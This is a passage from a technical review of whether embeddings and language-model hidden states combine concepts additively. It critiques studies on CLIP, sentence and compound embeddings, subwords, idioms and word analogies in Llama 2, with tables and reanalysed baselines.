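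Even the sums that explained 83% don't record which color belongs to which shape. A red cube with a blue sphere and a blue cube with a red sphere have the same four concept vectors, so their sums are identical. Using one vector per object (red cube, blue sphere) preserves the pairing, and sums of these vectors explained 90% for text and 75% for images. In computer-drawn scenes of shapes from the CLEVR dataset, the researchers subtracted one object's vector from a scene's embedding, added another's, and always retrieved the edited scene.

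They then subtracted the colour and shape vectors from the scene embeddings and trained new linear classifiers on what was left. These could hardly identify single colours or shapes, but they identified whole objects with 99% accuracy for text and 85% for images. So the interaction residual, a small share of the variance in text, contains the information about which colour goes with which shape. Some of this information may come from sources other than training, since classifiers could still identify objects with 66% accuracy from the residual of an untrained image encoder.

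CLIP still confuses such scenes when it compares images with captions. Uselis and colleagues attribute this to interactions that follow no simple rule, so the two encoders share no pattern they can apply to new objects. They also trained small transformers on artificial scenes. With enough different objects in training, these models paired colours and shapes correctly for objects they had never seen. Sums of concept vectors alone could not reproduce this pairing, but adding products of concept vectors could. Generalising to new pairings therefore required a regular interaction, which would appear as error in a purely additive model.

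### From one output vector to token states

The lemmas about decomposable sets apply to any vectors, including a language model's hidden states. The independence theorem applies only to the last layer, and in a changed form. A language model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its final hidden state with that token's output vector, so output vectors take the place of images. Because the next-token probabilities for each text must sum to one, only their ratios are informative. If the differences between output vectors span the space, the final hidden states are decomposable exactly when the log odds between any two next tokens are a sum of one number for the word and one for the context.

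That strong condition fails on the month-interval task that Arora and colleagues studied, where the right answer depends on the given months jointly. No such equivalence exists for earlier layers, because more layers process their hidden states before the model makes a prediction. The necessity theorem has a similar limit. It could apply to linear classifiers trained on hidden states, but a model's own later layers are not linear, so the model could generalise even if its hidden states do not decompose into sums.

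CLIP's difficulty with two objects does not carry over directly to language models either. CLIP's text encoder must represent both colour–object pairs in one vector, but a language model keeps a vector for every token, so the state at "house" can contain red while the state at "bike" contains green. Uselis and colleagues cite studies that found identifiers linking related tokens in language models' hidden states.

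The Stable Diffusion pictures come closest to a test on token states. The image generator receives a vector for every token of the prompt, so Trager and colleagues joined these into one vector and computed ideal words from it. Part of the additivity is automatic because CLIP-type text encoders, like GPT-type models, compute each token's state from only that token and the text before it. The state at "green" is therefore identical in "green house" and "green bike". Its double difference is zero whatever the model has learned, and only the states from the noun onwards can show an interaction. In a GPT-type model, a test of additivity is informative only at or after the later of the two factors.

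## Predicting the embedding of an unseen combination from its parts

Averaging over a complete grid gives the best-fitting sums for combinations already embedded. A harder test is to leave one combination out and predict its embedding from others that share its parts. Researchers have tried versions of this test on sentences, compound words and words split into pieces.

### Sentences as sums of concepts

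In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues took 2,458 sentences from a collection of dialogues about everyday tasks. Each sentence has labels for three or four of 47 concepts. For example, "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" has the labels location, theatre name and genre. The sentences contain 90 different combinations of concepts. The researchers averaged the embeddings of all sentences with the same combination, about 27 sentences each, and modelled every average as a sum of one vector per concept:

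u(location, theatre name, genre) ≈ x_location + x_theatre + x_genre

Least squares gives the 47 vectors with the smallest total squared error. The equation has no separate term for the mean, so each concept vector has to include about a third of the mean. The researchers left out each combination in turn, predicted its average embedding from the other 89, and compared the scores with those from 100 shuffles of the concept labels.

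The table shows results for SBERT (a small six-layer sentence encoder), an OpenAI embedding model and Llama 2. Hits@5 is the share of predictions that have the true embedding among their five nearest neighbours. The gain is the real cosine minus the permuted cosine. The last column is the gain divided by its maximum possible value, which is one minus the permuted cosine.

| Model | Cosine, real | Cosine, permuted | Hits@5, real | Hits@5, permuted | Gain | Share of possible gain |
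|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.290 | 0.56 |
| OpenAI | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.281 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.120 | 0.65 |

All three models do clearly better than with shuffled labels, but their ranking depends on the measure. Llama 2 has the highest raw cosine, the smallest gain and the largest share of the possible gain. Guo and colleagues describe its improvement as less substantial, which is true of the gain and of Hits@5. The share is a fairer way to compare cosines because it accounts for the models' different baselines.

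### Guessing the mean

The permuted baseline is also easier to beat than it looks. A fit to shuffled labels predicts roughly the overall mean plus noise, and the noise is large because the procedure fits 47 vectors to only 89 averages. Always guessing the overall mean would therefore do better than this baseline.

If the shuffled predictions deviate from the mean by about as much as the true vectors do, guessing the mean should give a cosine of about the square root of the permuted cosine, by the same arithmetic as for the parallelogram test. This is 0.70 for SBERT, compared with 0.776 for the additive prediction, and 0.90 for Llama 2, compared with 0.936. The additive prediction is still better than the mean, but by much less than it is better than the permuted baseline. For permuted baselines between 0.49 and 0.99, an additive prediction has to achieve between 41% and 50% of the possible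 gain over the baseline just to match the mean.

### The last layer of SBERT

Guo and colleagues repeated the test on every layer of SBERT and concluded that additive compositionality peaks at layer 4 or 5, then drops abruptly at the last layer. They attribute the drop to the last layer being specialised for its task. The table lists their figures and adds the gain, the share of the possible gain and the estimated score for guessing the mean.

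| Layer | Cosine, real | Cosine, permuted | Gain | Share of possible gain | Guessing the mean (estimate) | Hits@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 0.108 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.937 | 0.867 | 0.070 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.082 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.940 | 0.833 | 0.107 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 0.111 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
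| 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 0.114 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.290 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

From layer 5 to layer 6, the last layer, the raw cosine falls from 0.941 to 0.776, but the gain over the permuted baseline rises from 0.114 to 0.290. The share of the possible gain falls from 0.66 to 0.56. So the measure determines whether layer 6 looks better or worse than layer 5.

Most of the fall in raw cosine comes from the mean vector, which all sentences share. SBERT's final embeddings were trained to have a high cosine for sentences with similar meanings and a low one for others, which probably removed much of this vector. The share of the possible gain corrects for this best, so a modest decline is the most plausible reading, though even that is uncertain. Hits@5 falls from its peak of 0.66 to 0.59, but that is about six combinations out of 90, and scores in this range have a standard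 error of about 0.05.

### Before and after training

The researchers also tested BERT at six stages of training, using the vector of the special token that BERT places at the start of every text.

| Training steps | Cosine, real | Cosine, permuted | Gain | Share of possible gain | Guessing the mean (estimate) | Hits@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
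| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 0.107 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 40,000 | 0.877 | 0.772 | 0.105 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 0.088 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.955 | 0.915 | 0.040 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.044 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that compositionality increases steadily with training, citing the real cosine and the squared error. But after 20,000 steps the permuted cosine rises even more than the real cosine, so the gain over the permuted cosine shrinks by more than half. The share of the possible gain jumps early in training and then stays near 0.5. The squared error isn't better evidence, because it depends on the vectors' lengths. It was 29 before training, 65 after 20,000 steps and 21 at the end.

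Untrained BERT has the highest cosine, 0.9884, but the cosine with shuffled labels is almost the same, 0.9882. The untrained network's Hits@5 of 0.44 is harder to explain, because it is ten times the value with shuffled labels and equal to the score after a million training steps. The two measures can disagree because a few very poor predictions may cancel the gain in average cosine while lowering Hits@5 only slightly.

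These hits most likely come from shared words. A network with random weights still gives each word its own vector and mixes these vectors into the start token. Sentences about theatres contain words such as "movie" and "playing", so their average embeddings have something in common even though the network has learned nothing about theatres. Untrained CLIP similarly produced roughly parallel edges for captions with words in common. Training may have replaced some of this word overlap in BERT with learned structure that scores about the same, so the untrained result doesn't prove that the trained model relies on shared words alone.

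Shared words can greatly affect how well embeddings match people's judgments of phrase similarity. *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (Yu and Ettinger, 2020) compared the cosines between two-word phrase embeddings from five BERT-type models with people's ratings of how similar the phrases are. The cosines matched the ratings well on 3,345 pairs, many of which shared a word. Among the 410 of these pairs that have the same two words in opposite orders, such as "law school" and "school law", the correlation often fell to roughly zero.

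A purely additive model with one vector per word would give both orders of a two-word phrase the same embedding, so it could not distinguish pairs that mean nearly the same thing, like "adult female" and "female adult", from pairs that don't, like "law school" and "school law". The models' embeddings differed between the two orders, but in most cases the differences did not match differences in meaning. Giving the models a full sentence as context improved the correlations somewhat.

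### What averaging hides

Averaging over the sentences for each combination makes the additive model look better than it would on single sentences. Suppose concepts account for 10% of the variance between sentences, and the other 90% is unrelated from one sentence to the next. Averaging 27 sentences divides the unrelated variance by 27, so concepts account for 75% of the variance between averages. The model can therefore predict an average well and still predict almost every sentence in it poorly.

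The other datasets in the same study fit this pattern. The researchers sorted 6,040 users of a film-rating site into 14 groups by age and gender, averaged each group's embeddings, and predicted the averages with a cosine of 0.97. They also predicted the word2vec vectors of 278 single words, such as "weightiness", from their roots and suffixes. These vectors were not averaged, and the cosine was only 0.44. The two kinds of embedding are very different, so averaging is probably not the only reason for the gap.

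Averaging also removes most of the information about a concept's particular value, since Newark and San Francisco are both labeled "location" and averaged together with many other places. The test therefore concerns whether a sentence mentions a location, and does not show whether the vector for a particular city adds to the vector for a particular film genre.

The average embedding for a concept also includes the topic its sentences share. Every sentence with a theatre name is about going to see something, so the vector for "theatre name" can contain the topic of films as a whole. This may raise Hits@5 considerably. If the 90 combinations fell into 18 topics of five each, a prediction that identified only the topic would have that topic's five combinations as its nearest neighbours and always score a hit. Shuffling the labels only within each topic would show how much of the score depends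 on the concepts themselves.

In one analysis of individual sentences, Guo and colleagues searched for the weighted sum of concept labels and the weighted sum of embedding coordinates that correlate most strongly with each other. For SBERT and the OpenAI model, the correlations were significantly higher than with shuffled labels. This shows that the embeddings of single sentences contain linear information about their concepts, but it doesn't test whether the concepts' effects add. A concept with a consistent average effect can produce a correlation even if it also interacts strongly with the other concepts in the sentence.

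### Compound words

Compounds can be studied without averaging, because a researcher can embed "book", "store" and "bookstore" separately and compare the vectors. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) did this for 8,956 English compounds, using embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and BERT's start token. It tested six ways of predicting a compound's vector from the vectors of its two parts, u and v. Plain addition predicts u + v. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, fits one matrix for the first part and another for the second, and predicts W₁u + W₂v.

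They compared the cosines between predicted and true vectors with the cosines between 1,000 random pairs of compounds, such as "bookstore" and "seashell". The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different the two distributions of cosines are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap.

| Model | Cosine, addition | Cosine, ridge | Divergence, addition | Divergence, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
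| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.829 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.819 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.289 | 0.501 |

Ridge regression fits best and plain addition comes close, at least by divergence. BERT has the highest cosines and by far the lowest divergences, because any two of its compounds have similar vectors. The OpenAI model has the lowest cosines, but its predictions can be distinguished from random pairs almost as clearly as Google's.

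Both methods are additive in that each part contributes a vector that doesn't depend on the other part. Plain addition is stricter because it requires that vector to be the part's own embedding, whereas ridge regression, like ideal words, allows it to be something else. The small difference in divergence suggests that a word's contribution to a compound mostly resembles its embedding on its own. Some of ridge regression's lead may also be due to overfitting, since it has more than a million weights even for BERT, and Nagar and colleagues mention separate training and test compounds only for the small neural network they also tried.

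That network could have captured interactions between the parts, yet it did no better than ridge regression. This is only weak evidence that there are no interactions, because the network's last hidden layer had just 128 units. Its predictions could therefore vary in at most 128 dimensions, while the embeddings have 768 to 3,072.

A random pair of compounds is also too easy a baseline for a sum of two vectors. If the random cosine is B, then the sum of two *unrelated* words' vectors has an expected cosine with the compound of about

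B × √(2 / (1 + B))

The sum scores 0.67 when B, the score of a single unrelated vector, is 0.6, and 0.92 when B is 0.9. The sum scores higher because adding two vectors partly cancels their deviations and leaves more of the shared mean. Predicting "bookstore" from the parts of "seashell" would be a fairer comparison.

In a second test, Nagar and colleagues combined 25 adjectives with 25 nouns, using only plain addition. For the Google and Mistral models, the sum of the embeddings of "red" and "ball" was closer to the embedding of "red ball" than either word's embedding was, and almost as close as the embedding of "red-colored ball". BERT's divergence rose to 0.54 in this test but was still the lowest of the four models.

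The researchers suggest several reasons for BERT's poor results, including its use of context from both sides, its training to predict hidden words, its smaller size and the way it splits words. A simpler explanation is that the test used the vector of BERT's start token, which BERT's original training did not prepare for comparison by cosine. The other three models are sold for that purpose. In Yu and Ettinger's experiments, averages of the token vectors matched human similarity ratings better than the start token's vector did.

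Nagar and colleagues invented 10,000 new compounds, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut", to test whether the models had memorised real ones. With Mistral's embeddings, plain addition predicted the invented compounds slightly better than real ones (0.862 against 0.854). They conclude that compositionality arises from the models' architecture rather than their training. That doesn't follow, because a trained model can apply what it has learned to new words. Testing the same architecture with random weights would distinguish between the two explanations.

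### Words rebuilt from subwords

Tokenizers create a similar problem inside single words. A model may receive "limit" as one token or as "li" and "mit", and neither piece means anything related to limits. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) collected 3,432 words that six language models can represent either way for *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*. They fed each piece to the model separately and added the two vectors. They used 2,745 of the words to fit the rotation that best mapped these sums onto the whole words' vectors. They applied it to the other 687 words and checked whether the nearest whole-word vector was the right one.

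Addition beat multiplying the vectors or taking their absolute difference in all six models, but its accuracy varied greatly between them:

- In Aya-expanse and Gemma 2, it stayed high through the later layers.
- In Falcon and Qwen2.5, it was high in the early layers and dropped in the later ones.
- In Llama 3 and 3.1, it was moderate at the input and dropped almost immediately.

The versions of these models without instruction tuning showed nearly the same patterns. Words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared" and "hotpot", did better than words without them, such as "progress".

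The fitted rotation makes this a weaker claim than additivity. A rotation preserves the distances and angles between the sums, so success means that the sums and the whole-word vectors are arranged similarly. Before the rotation, the sum for "limit" could be far from the vector for "limit".

Peng and colleagues then fed both pieces to the model together and added the resulting vectors. Accuracy rose in every model and became high in the middle layers of Llama 3 and 3.1. They take this to mean that some models need to process the pieces in the same context before the vectors combine linearly. But when the model processes "mit" after "li", its vector for "mit" may already represent the whole word. If so, the sum includes the answer, and this version no longer predicts a whole from separate parts. Position could also contribute to the rise in accuracy, since a piece fed alone may be the first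 token, and in GPT-2 any two first tokens have nearly the same vector.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how Llama 2 rebuilds words that are split into pieces. They compared two vectors from near the end of the network, one at the split word's last piece and one for the same word as a single token. The cosine similarity was 0.94 for "fo" + "lder" but 0.51 for "fo" + "od". Among the fifth of words with the highest cosines, the model's top guess for the next token was the same as for the unsplit word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

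To find the cause, they copied parts of the computation from a successful word into a failed one and measured how much of the gap in cosine this closed. Most of the work happens in the model's second layer:

| Pair | Attention output copied | Feed-forward output copied |
|---|---|---|
| Different first pieces ("po" + "or", "err" + "or") | 53% | Less than 53% |
| Same first piece ("fo" + "lder", "fo" + "od") | 1% | 53% |

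The second row is the most informative about additivity. The attention outputs at the second piece had an average cosine of 0.95 when the first piece was the same, compared with 0.74 when it differed. So "fo" adds nearly the same vector to "lder" as to "od", much as the additive model requires. The feed-forward network then applies a nonlinear function to the total, and at this step one word succeeds and the other fails. The effect of context can therefore be almost additive in the attention output but depend strongly on the word after the feed-forward network.

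Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in 12 models, but they could study only common words that also exist as single tokens. Rare words and names, which models most need to build from pieces, have no single-token vector to compare with.

### Idioms and opaque compounds

Addition should fail when the meaning of a compound has little to do with its parts. For example, "hogwash" means nonsense, and a "hot dog" is a sausage in a bun. If embeddings represent meaning well, such compounds should have larger residuals than transparent ones like "bookstore".

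There is only weak evidence that addition works better for compounds with more predictable meanings. Nagar and colleagues correlated how well addition predicted a compound's embedding with how predictable people found its meaning. The correlations were 0.22 to 0.28 for the newer models, from Google, OpenAI and Mistral, and −0.11 for BERT. Opaque compounds fit worse in the newer models, but opacity explains less than a tenth of the variation in fit.

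Longer phrases gave even weaker results in older models. In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig (2022) predicted the vectors of 823,000 phrases from the two parts of each phrase. For most models, their best method was a weighted sum of the parts plus a constant vector. They applied it to about 1,000 idioms and ordinary phrases for which three people had rated how far the meaning follows from the parts. Across four models and two ways of extracting a vector, the correlation between these ratings and how well the method predicted the phrase's vector ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. When they paired idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, predictions for the best model were worse for the idiom in only 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

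A good additive fit to an idiom's embedding can be a success for the additive model, or it can mean that the embedding misses the idiom's meaning. To distinguish these cases, He, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, replaced idioms within sentences. For example, they replaced "eager beaver" with either "hardworking person", which has the same meaning, or "impatient rodent", which swaps each word for a synonym. If the embedding captures the idiom's meaning, the first replacement should change the embedding less than the second.

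One study tested 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds in models from word2vec to Llama 2. Because cosine similarities were generally high, it also inserted random compounds of similar frequency and used the resulting similarity as the lower limit of the scale. The embeddings mostly reflected the individual words and did not yet represent idiomatic meaning accurately, even where raw similarities were high. If adding the word vectors closely predicts an idiom's embedding in these models, the embedding is more likely to be faulty than to show successful composition.

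Some failures of plain addition disappear when each word gets a better vector. Shen and Baayen (2026), in *Compound Interpretation Is Based on Analogy*, studied 44,731 Mandarin compounds with static embeddings. Their model adds the vectors of the two parts, the average shift in other compounds that share the first part, and the average shift in those that share the second. It predicted unseen compounds better than a single pair of matrices fitted to the whole vocabulary, except for three-character compounds, many of which share their parts with few other compounds to average over.

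This model is still additive because each average shift depends on only one of the two parts. The improvement means that part of what looked like interaction was a consistent change in what a word contributes to compounds. Some compounds still can't be predicted this way. The character for "book" contributes similar meanings to "bookshop" and "bookshelf", but it also appears in the word for "secretary", whose embedding can't be predicted by averaging over the character's other compounds.

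A model can still process an idiom that it embeds poorly. Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, found attention heads in transformers that are often active across different idioms, and stronger attention between an idiom's own tokens. The model may therefore use an idiom's meaning at particular tokens and layers, even if a single vector for the whole phrase looks like the sum of its words.

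## Word analogies in the hidden states of Llama 2

The parallelogram test applies vector arithmetic to relations between words. If every capital differs from its country by the same vector, Athens − Greece + China should be closest to Beijing. This is a double-difference test that varies the nation and the kind of name (country or capital), but not the context. The test works well on Llama 2's hidden states after a suitable transformation. But studies of static embeddings had already found that it can succeed even when the offset differs from one word pair to another.

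### Right answers without consistent offsets

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested three sets of word2vec vectors on the 14 kinds of analogy in the standard dataset by Mikolov and colleagues. When any word in the vocabulary was allowed as an answer, the word nearest to Athens − Greece + China was usually "China". Over all the questions, with one set of vectors, the nearest word was the one in the position of "China" in 93% of cases and the one in the position of "Athens" in another 5%. This doesn't show up in the usual scoring, which excludes the three words in the question.

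When the start word is excluded from the possible answers, the analogy method often returns the start word's nearest neighbour, which may be the right answer whatever the offset is. For plurals, ignoring the offset and returning that neighbour was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still right 45% of the time.

Across all categories, the full method had an accuracy of 0.60 in one set of vectors, compared with about 0.24 for choosing the nearest neighbour. In another set, the accuracies were 0.53 and 0.11. The second set gave better evidence of consistent offsets despite its lower accuracy, because closeness explained less of its score.

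Linzen also reversed the questions. The offset from country to capital is the offset from capital to country with its sign changed, so a test of offsets should give the same accuracy in both directions. Accuracy fell by 11 points on average. For common capitals it was 90% from capital to country and 53% from country to capital. For US cities it fell from 69% to 17%, probably because many cities share a state.

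### Measuring the offsets themselves

Fournier and colleagues separated these influences algebraically. Let c be the start word and d the target, with o = a − b for the known pair's offset and o′ = d − c for the target pair's. Leaving aside vector lengths, the match between prediction and target is

(c + o)·d = c·d + o·o′ + o·c

The first term measures how close "China" and "Beijing" are, and the second measures how well the two offsets agree. The third is the same for every candidate answer. In word2vec, the first term was by far the largest, and the second was positive but almost always smaller.

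The same quantities explain why the start word wins when it is allowed to. The prediction c + o lies at a squared distance of |o|² from the start word and |o − o′|² from the target. The target is nearer only if

2 o·o′ > |o′|²

If the offsets have equal lengths, their cosine must exceed 0.5. Fournier and colleagues found average cosines far below that threshold. Accuracy on inflections such as plurals dropped from 69% to 10% when they allowed the question's words as answers.

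A cosine below 0.5 can still reflect a real regularity, so they measured the offsets directly. Offset concentration is the average cosine between the offsets of one relation. It can be positive just because countries lie in one region and capitals in another. France → Beijing would then be roughly parallel to China → Paris, so they also shuffled the pairings within each relation. Pairing consistency is the probability that two true offsets have a higher cosine than two shuffled ones, where chance is 0.5.

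| Relations in word2vec | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, such as plurals | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation, such as adding a suffix | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge, such as capitals | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning, such as antonyms | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

For world knowledge, the vector differences for shuffled pairs agree almost as well as those for true pairs, so most of the agreement comes from the general difference between two classes of word. Inflections have a clear regularity beyond that. A relation can be consistent even when accuracy on the strict test, which allows the question's own words as answers, is low. For inflections, BERT's static input embeddings had a pairing consistency of 0.821 but an accuracy of only 2% on that test.

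### Two kinds of copying head

In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave six current language models 846 unfinished analogies that people had already completed. On average, human raters preferred the answers of five of the models to the human answers, and the models' answers also fitted parallelograms better. But Liu and colleagues measured that fit in GloVe, a separate set of static embeddings, so the result doesn't show whether the models' own hidden states contain parallelograms.

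Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, looked for word analogies in the hidden states of Llama-2-7b. A hidden state for "boat" contains information about vehicles and water, but also about the word's first letter and grammatical number. They suspected that this other information interferes with arithmetic on meanings. To separate it from meaning, they used attention heads that *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) had identified in a copying task.

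In that task, the prompt was a sequence of random tokens, a name of several tokens, and then the same random sequence again, so the model could predict the name by copying it. The researchers took one head's output at the end of the second sequence and inserted it into a prompt with a different first half, where there was nothing to copy. If this made the *second* token of the name more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole name, and they ranked it highly as a concept head. To find token heads, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the effect on the first of those tokens.

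Llama 2 relies on both concept heads and token heads. Replacing the outputs of the top concept heads with averages made the model worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Doing the same to the top token heads made it fail at copying nonsense, and with 32 of them disabled, it paraphrased sentences that it should have repeated word for word.

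### The arithmetic step by step

Feucht, Wallace and Bau tested each relation as follows:

1. They put the same prefix before every word, such as "She travelled to" for countries and capitals.
2. They took the hidden state of the word's last token at a chosen layer.
3. They multiplied this state by a matrix L.
4. They computed La − Lb + Lc and checked whether its nearest neighbour among all the words in the task was Ld.

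The matrix L comes from the weights of the copying heads. An attention head multiplies a token's state by a value matrix V and then by an output matrix O, so multiplying the state by OV gives what the head would add to the residual stream if it attended to that token alone. L is the sum of OV over the top 80 concept heads (the concept lens) or the top 80 token heads (the token lens).

The number 80 came from a translation experiment in the earlier study. The researchers copied concept-head outputs from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one, and the model then gave the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. This worked best with about 80 heads.

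On capital cities, the concept lens raised accuracy from 47% with raw hidden states to 80%. Llama 2 is about as accurate when prompted with five examples, but the comparison favors the arithmetic because its answers can come only from words in the task, rather than from the model's whole vocabulary.

The concept lens also did best on family words such as "uncle" and "aunt". The token lens did best on relations that change a word's spelling. On analogies such as code − coding + dancing = dance, Feucht and colleagues report about 80% accuracy with the token lens and 30% with raw states. Both lenses worked for noun plurals, which change both meaning and spelling, but only the token lens worked for verb forms such as "search" and "searches".

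This split is good evidence that the lenses emphasise different information. Both lenses are sums of 80 matrices of the same kind, so a general benefit from multiplying by such a sum can't explain why each does better on its own type of relation. The split isn't perfect, because a sum over all of the model's heads did at least as well as either lens on adverbs, comparatives and superlatives.

### Whether the lens selects a subspace

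Both lenses have full rank, so neither deletes any direction, although the word "subspace" in the paper's title suggests that they do. Each head in Llama-2-7b can contribute at most 128 directions, but 80 heads together can easily cover all 4,096. Like rescaling, the lens therefore can't turn an inexact parallelogram into an exact one, but it can make the errors small compared with the distances between words.

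Feucht and colleagues then kept only the strongest components of each lens. Accuracy held up with as few as 256 components, about 6% of the total, so the information needed for these tasks fits into a much smaller space. But in the talk *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026), the low-rank versions are no better than the full lens. Apparently the full lens already gives the other directions too little weight to affect the nearest neighbour.

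Part of the gain over raw states could come from reducing the influence of rogue dimensions, an effect that isn't specific to concepts. The sum over all heads partly controls for this, and it did worse than the concept lens on capitals. Standardised hidden states would be a simpler comparison.

### Applying the controls

Feucht and colleagues included the question's words among the candidate answers. They describe the candidates as all the words in the task and note that wrong answers were often one of the three words in the sum. This is the strict test on which word2vec usually returned the start word, so closeness between "China" and "Beijing" alone can't produce a correct answer. By the inequality above, the target can rank above the start word only if the offsets are similar enough, which means a cosine above 0.5 if their lengths are equal. At 80% accuracy, most pairs of offsets meet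 this condition after the concept lens is applied.

The test also goes from country to capital, the harder direction for word2vec. But it is much easier than Linzen's test because the candidate answers are limited to 46 words instead of a whole vocabulary. The dataset's common capitals yield 506 questions from only 23 pairs, and these questions are far from independent, since each word appears in many of them.

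The paper compares the lenses with raw states, the sum over all heads and chance, but not with shuffled pairs such as Athens − Peru. If Athens − Peru worked almost as well as Athens − Greece, the offset would mainly provide a general step from countries to capitals, and the closeness of "China" and "Beijing" would identify the right capital. Another useful baseline would be to return the capital nearest to "China". If this alone reached 80%, the lens would mainly make each country resemble its own capital. Fournier and colleagues found that world-knowledge relations in word2vec depend heavily on the general step, so these controls matter most for the headline result.

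### Relations that cannot be a fixed offset

Some relations can't form parallelograms however well a model represents them. If "opposite of" were a fixed vector v, adding it to "possible" would give "impossible", and adding it again would have to give "possible" back. Then 2v = 0, so v = 0 and the two words would have the same vector. Feucht and colleagues expected poor results on the dataset's "opposite" task for this reason. The "next month" relation has a similar problem, since twelve steps lead back to the start.

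The argument holds for symmetric relations, but the pairs in the word2vec task put the plain word first and the word with the negative prefix second, as in "likely" and "unlikely". A fixed offset could represent adding a prefix, so the poor result on this task needs another explanation. The argument fits a second task better, where antonyms such as "wish" and "regret" have no natural order.

Analogies fail for a different reason when many words share one answer. One task pairs a letter with a word that begins with it, such as "R" and "remember". If R − remember exactly equaled R − rabbit, "remember" and "rabbit" would need identical vectors. A lens could bring these vectors closer together by shrinking everything except information about the first letter, but the token lens still did poorly on many tasks of this kind.

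### The context stays the same

In each of these tests, all the words in a task follow the same prefix. If the prefix adds the same vector to every word, that vector cancels out of the comparison, as a shared mean does. If it changes each word differently, those changes become part of the word vectors used in the arithmetic. The accuracy can be high or low in either case, so the 80% result reflects relations between words and is not evidence that the effects of context add as vectors.

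The prefix still affects accuracy. When Feucht and colleagues repeated the tests without one, accuracy on currencies fell sharply, perhaps because a word like "real" isn't recognisable as money on its own. Accuracy on common capitals rose slightly. Each of these two experiments kept its context fixed. To test across contexts, a researcher could compute Athens − Greece after one prefix, add it to "China" after another, and look for "Beijing" after that second prefix.

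### A vector moved between contexts

An older experiment moved a vector between contexts and measured the model's output. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 Medium one solved example and then asked it for the capital of Poland. They applied the model's output layer to the hidden state after each layer to see which word ranked highest. The top word was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and changed to "Warsaw" at layer 19. The feed-forward network in layer 19 caused the change by adding a vector to the hidden state.

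They then used this vector from the Poland prompt in prompts that had nothing to do with capitals. One prompt repeated "table mug free China" so that the model would predict "China" next. When the vector replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23, the model predicted "Beijing" instead. The vector came from a single example but worked on other countries, so it was in effect an early steering vector.

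The vector made the right capital the top prediction for only 21.3% of countries, although it improved the capital's typical rank from about tenth to third. A similar vector for capitalising a word succeeded in 53.5% of cases, and one for the past tense in 7.8%. In about 37% of the capital-city cases the vector had no real effect, and the most common result was that the country remained the top prediction. On the larger GPT-J, only capitalisation worked as strongly.

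The baseline was the unmodified model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of adding the vector from that of switching off six feed-forward networks. Adding a vector from an unrelated task instead would separate the two. Still, switching off the networks can hardly explain why a vector taken from a prompt about Warsaw favours Beijing.

The mechanism seems to be limited to facts the model has to recall. When Merullo and colleagues put the answer in the prompt, removing feed-forward networks reduced accuracy much less. In BLOOM, removing 24 of them lowered accuracy on a colour-naming task by 17% when the model could copy the answer, and by 73% when it had to change the word's capitalisation.

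Feucht and colleagues speculate that these added vectors may be the same as Athens − Greece after the concept lens, and that later feed-forward networks use the arrangement that concept heads produce. They don't compare the vectors, and the two experiments used different models. Computing both vectors in one model and measuring their cosine similarity would be a first test.

*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer trained on question–answer sentences learns to extract a task vector and add it to the query. But the artificial data already contain the parallelogram. For a given task, apart from noise, each query word is either 0.1a + b or 0.1a − b, and its answer is a + b or a − b respectively, so every answer differs from its query by 0.9a. The proof therefore explains how training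 could find and use a fixed offset, but not why real words should have one.

### Uncovering structure or selecting for it

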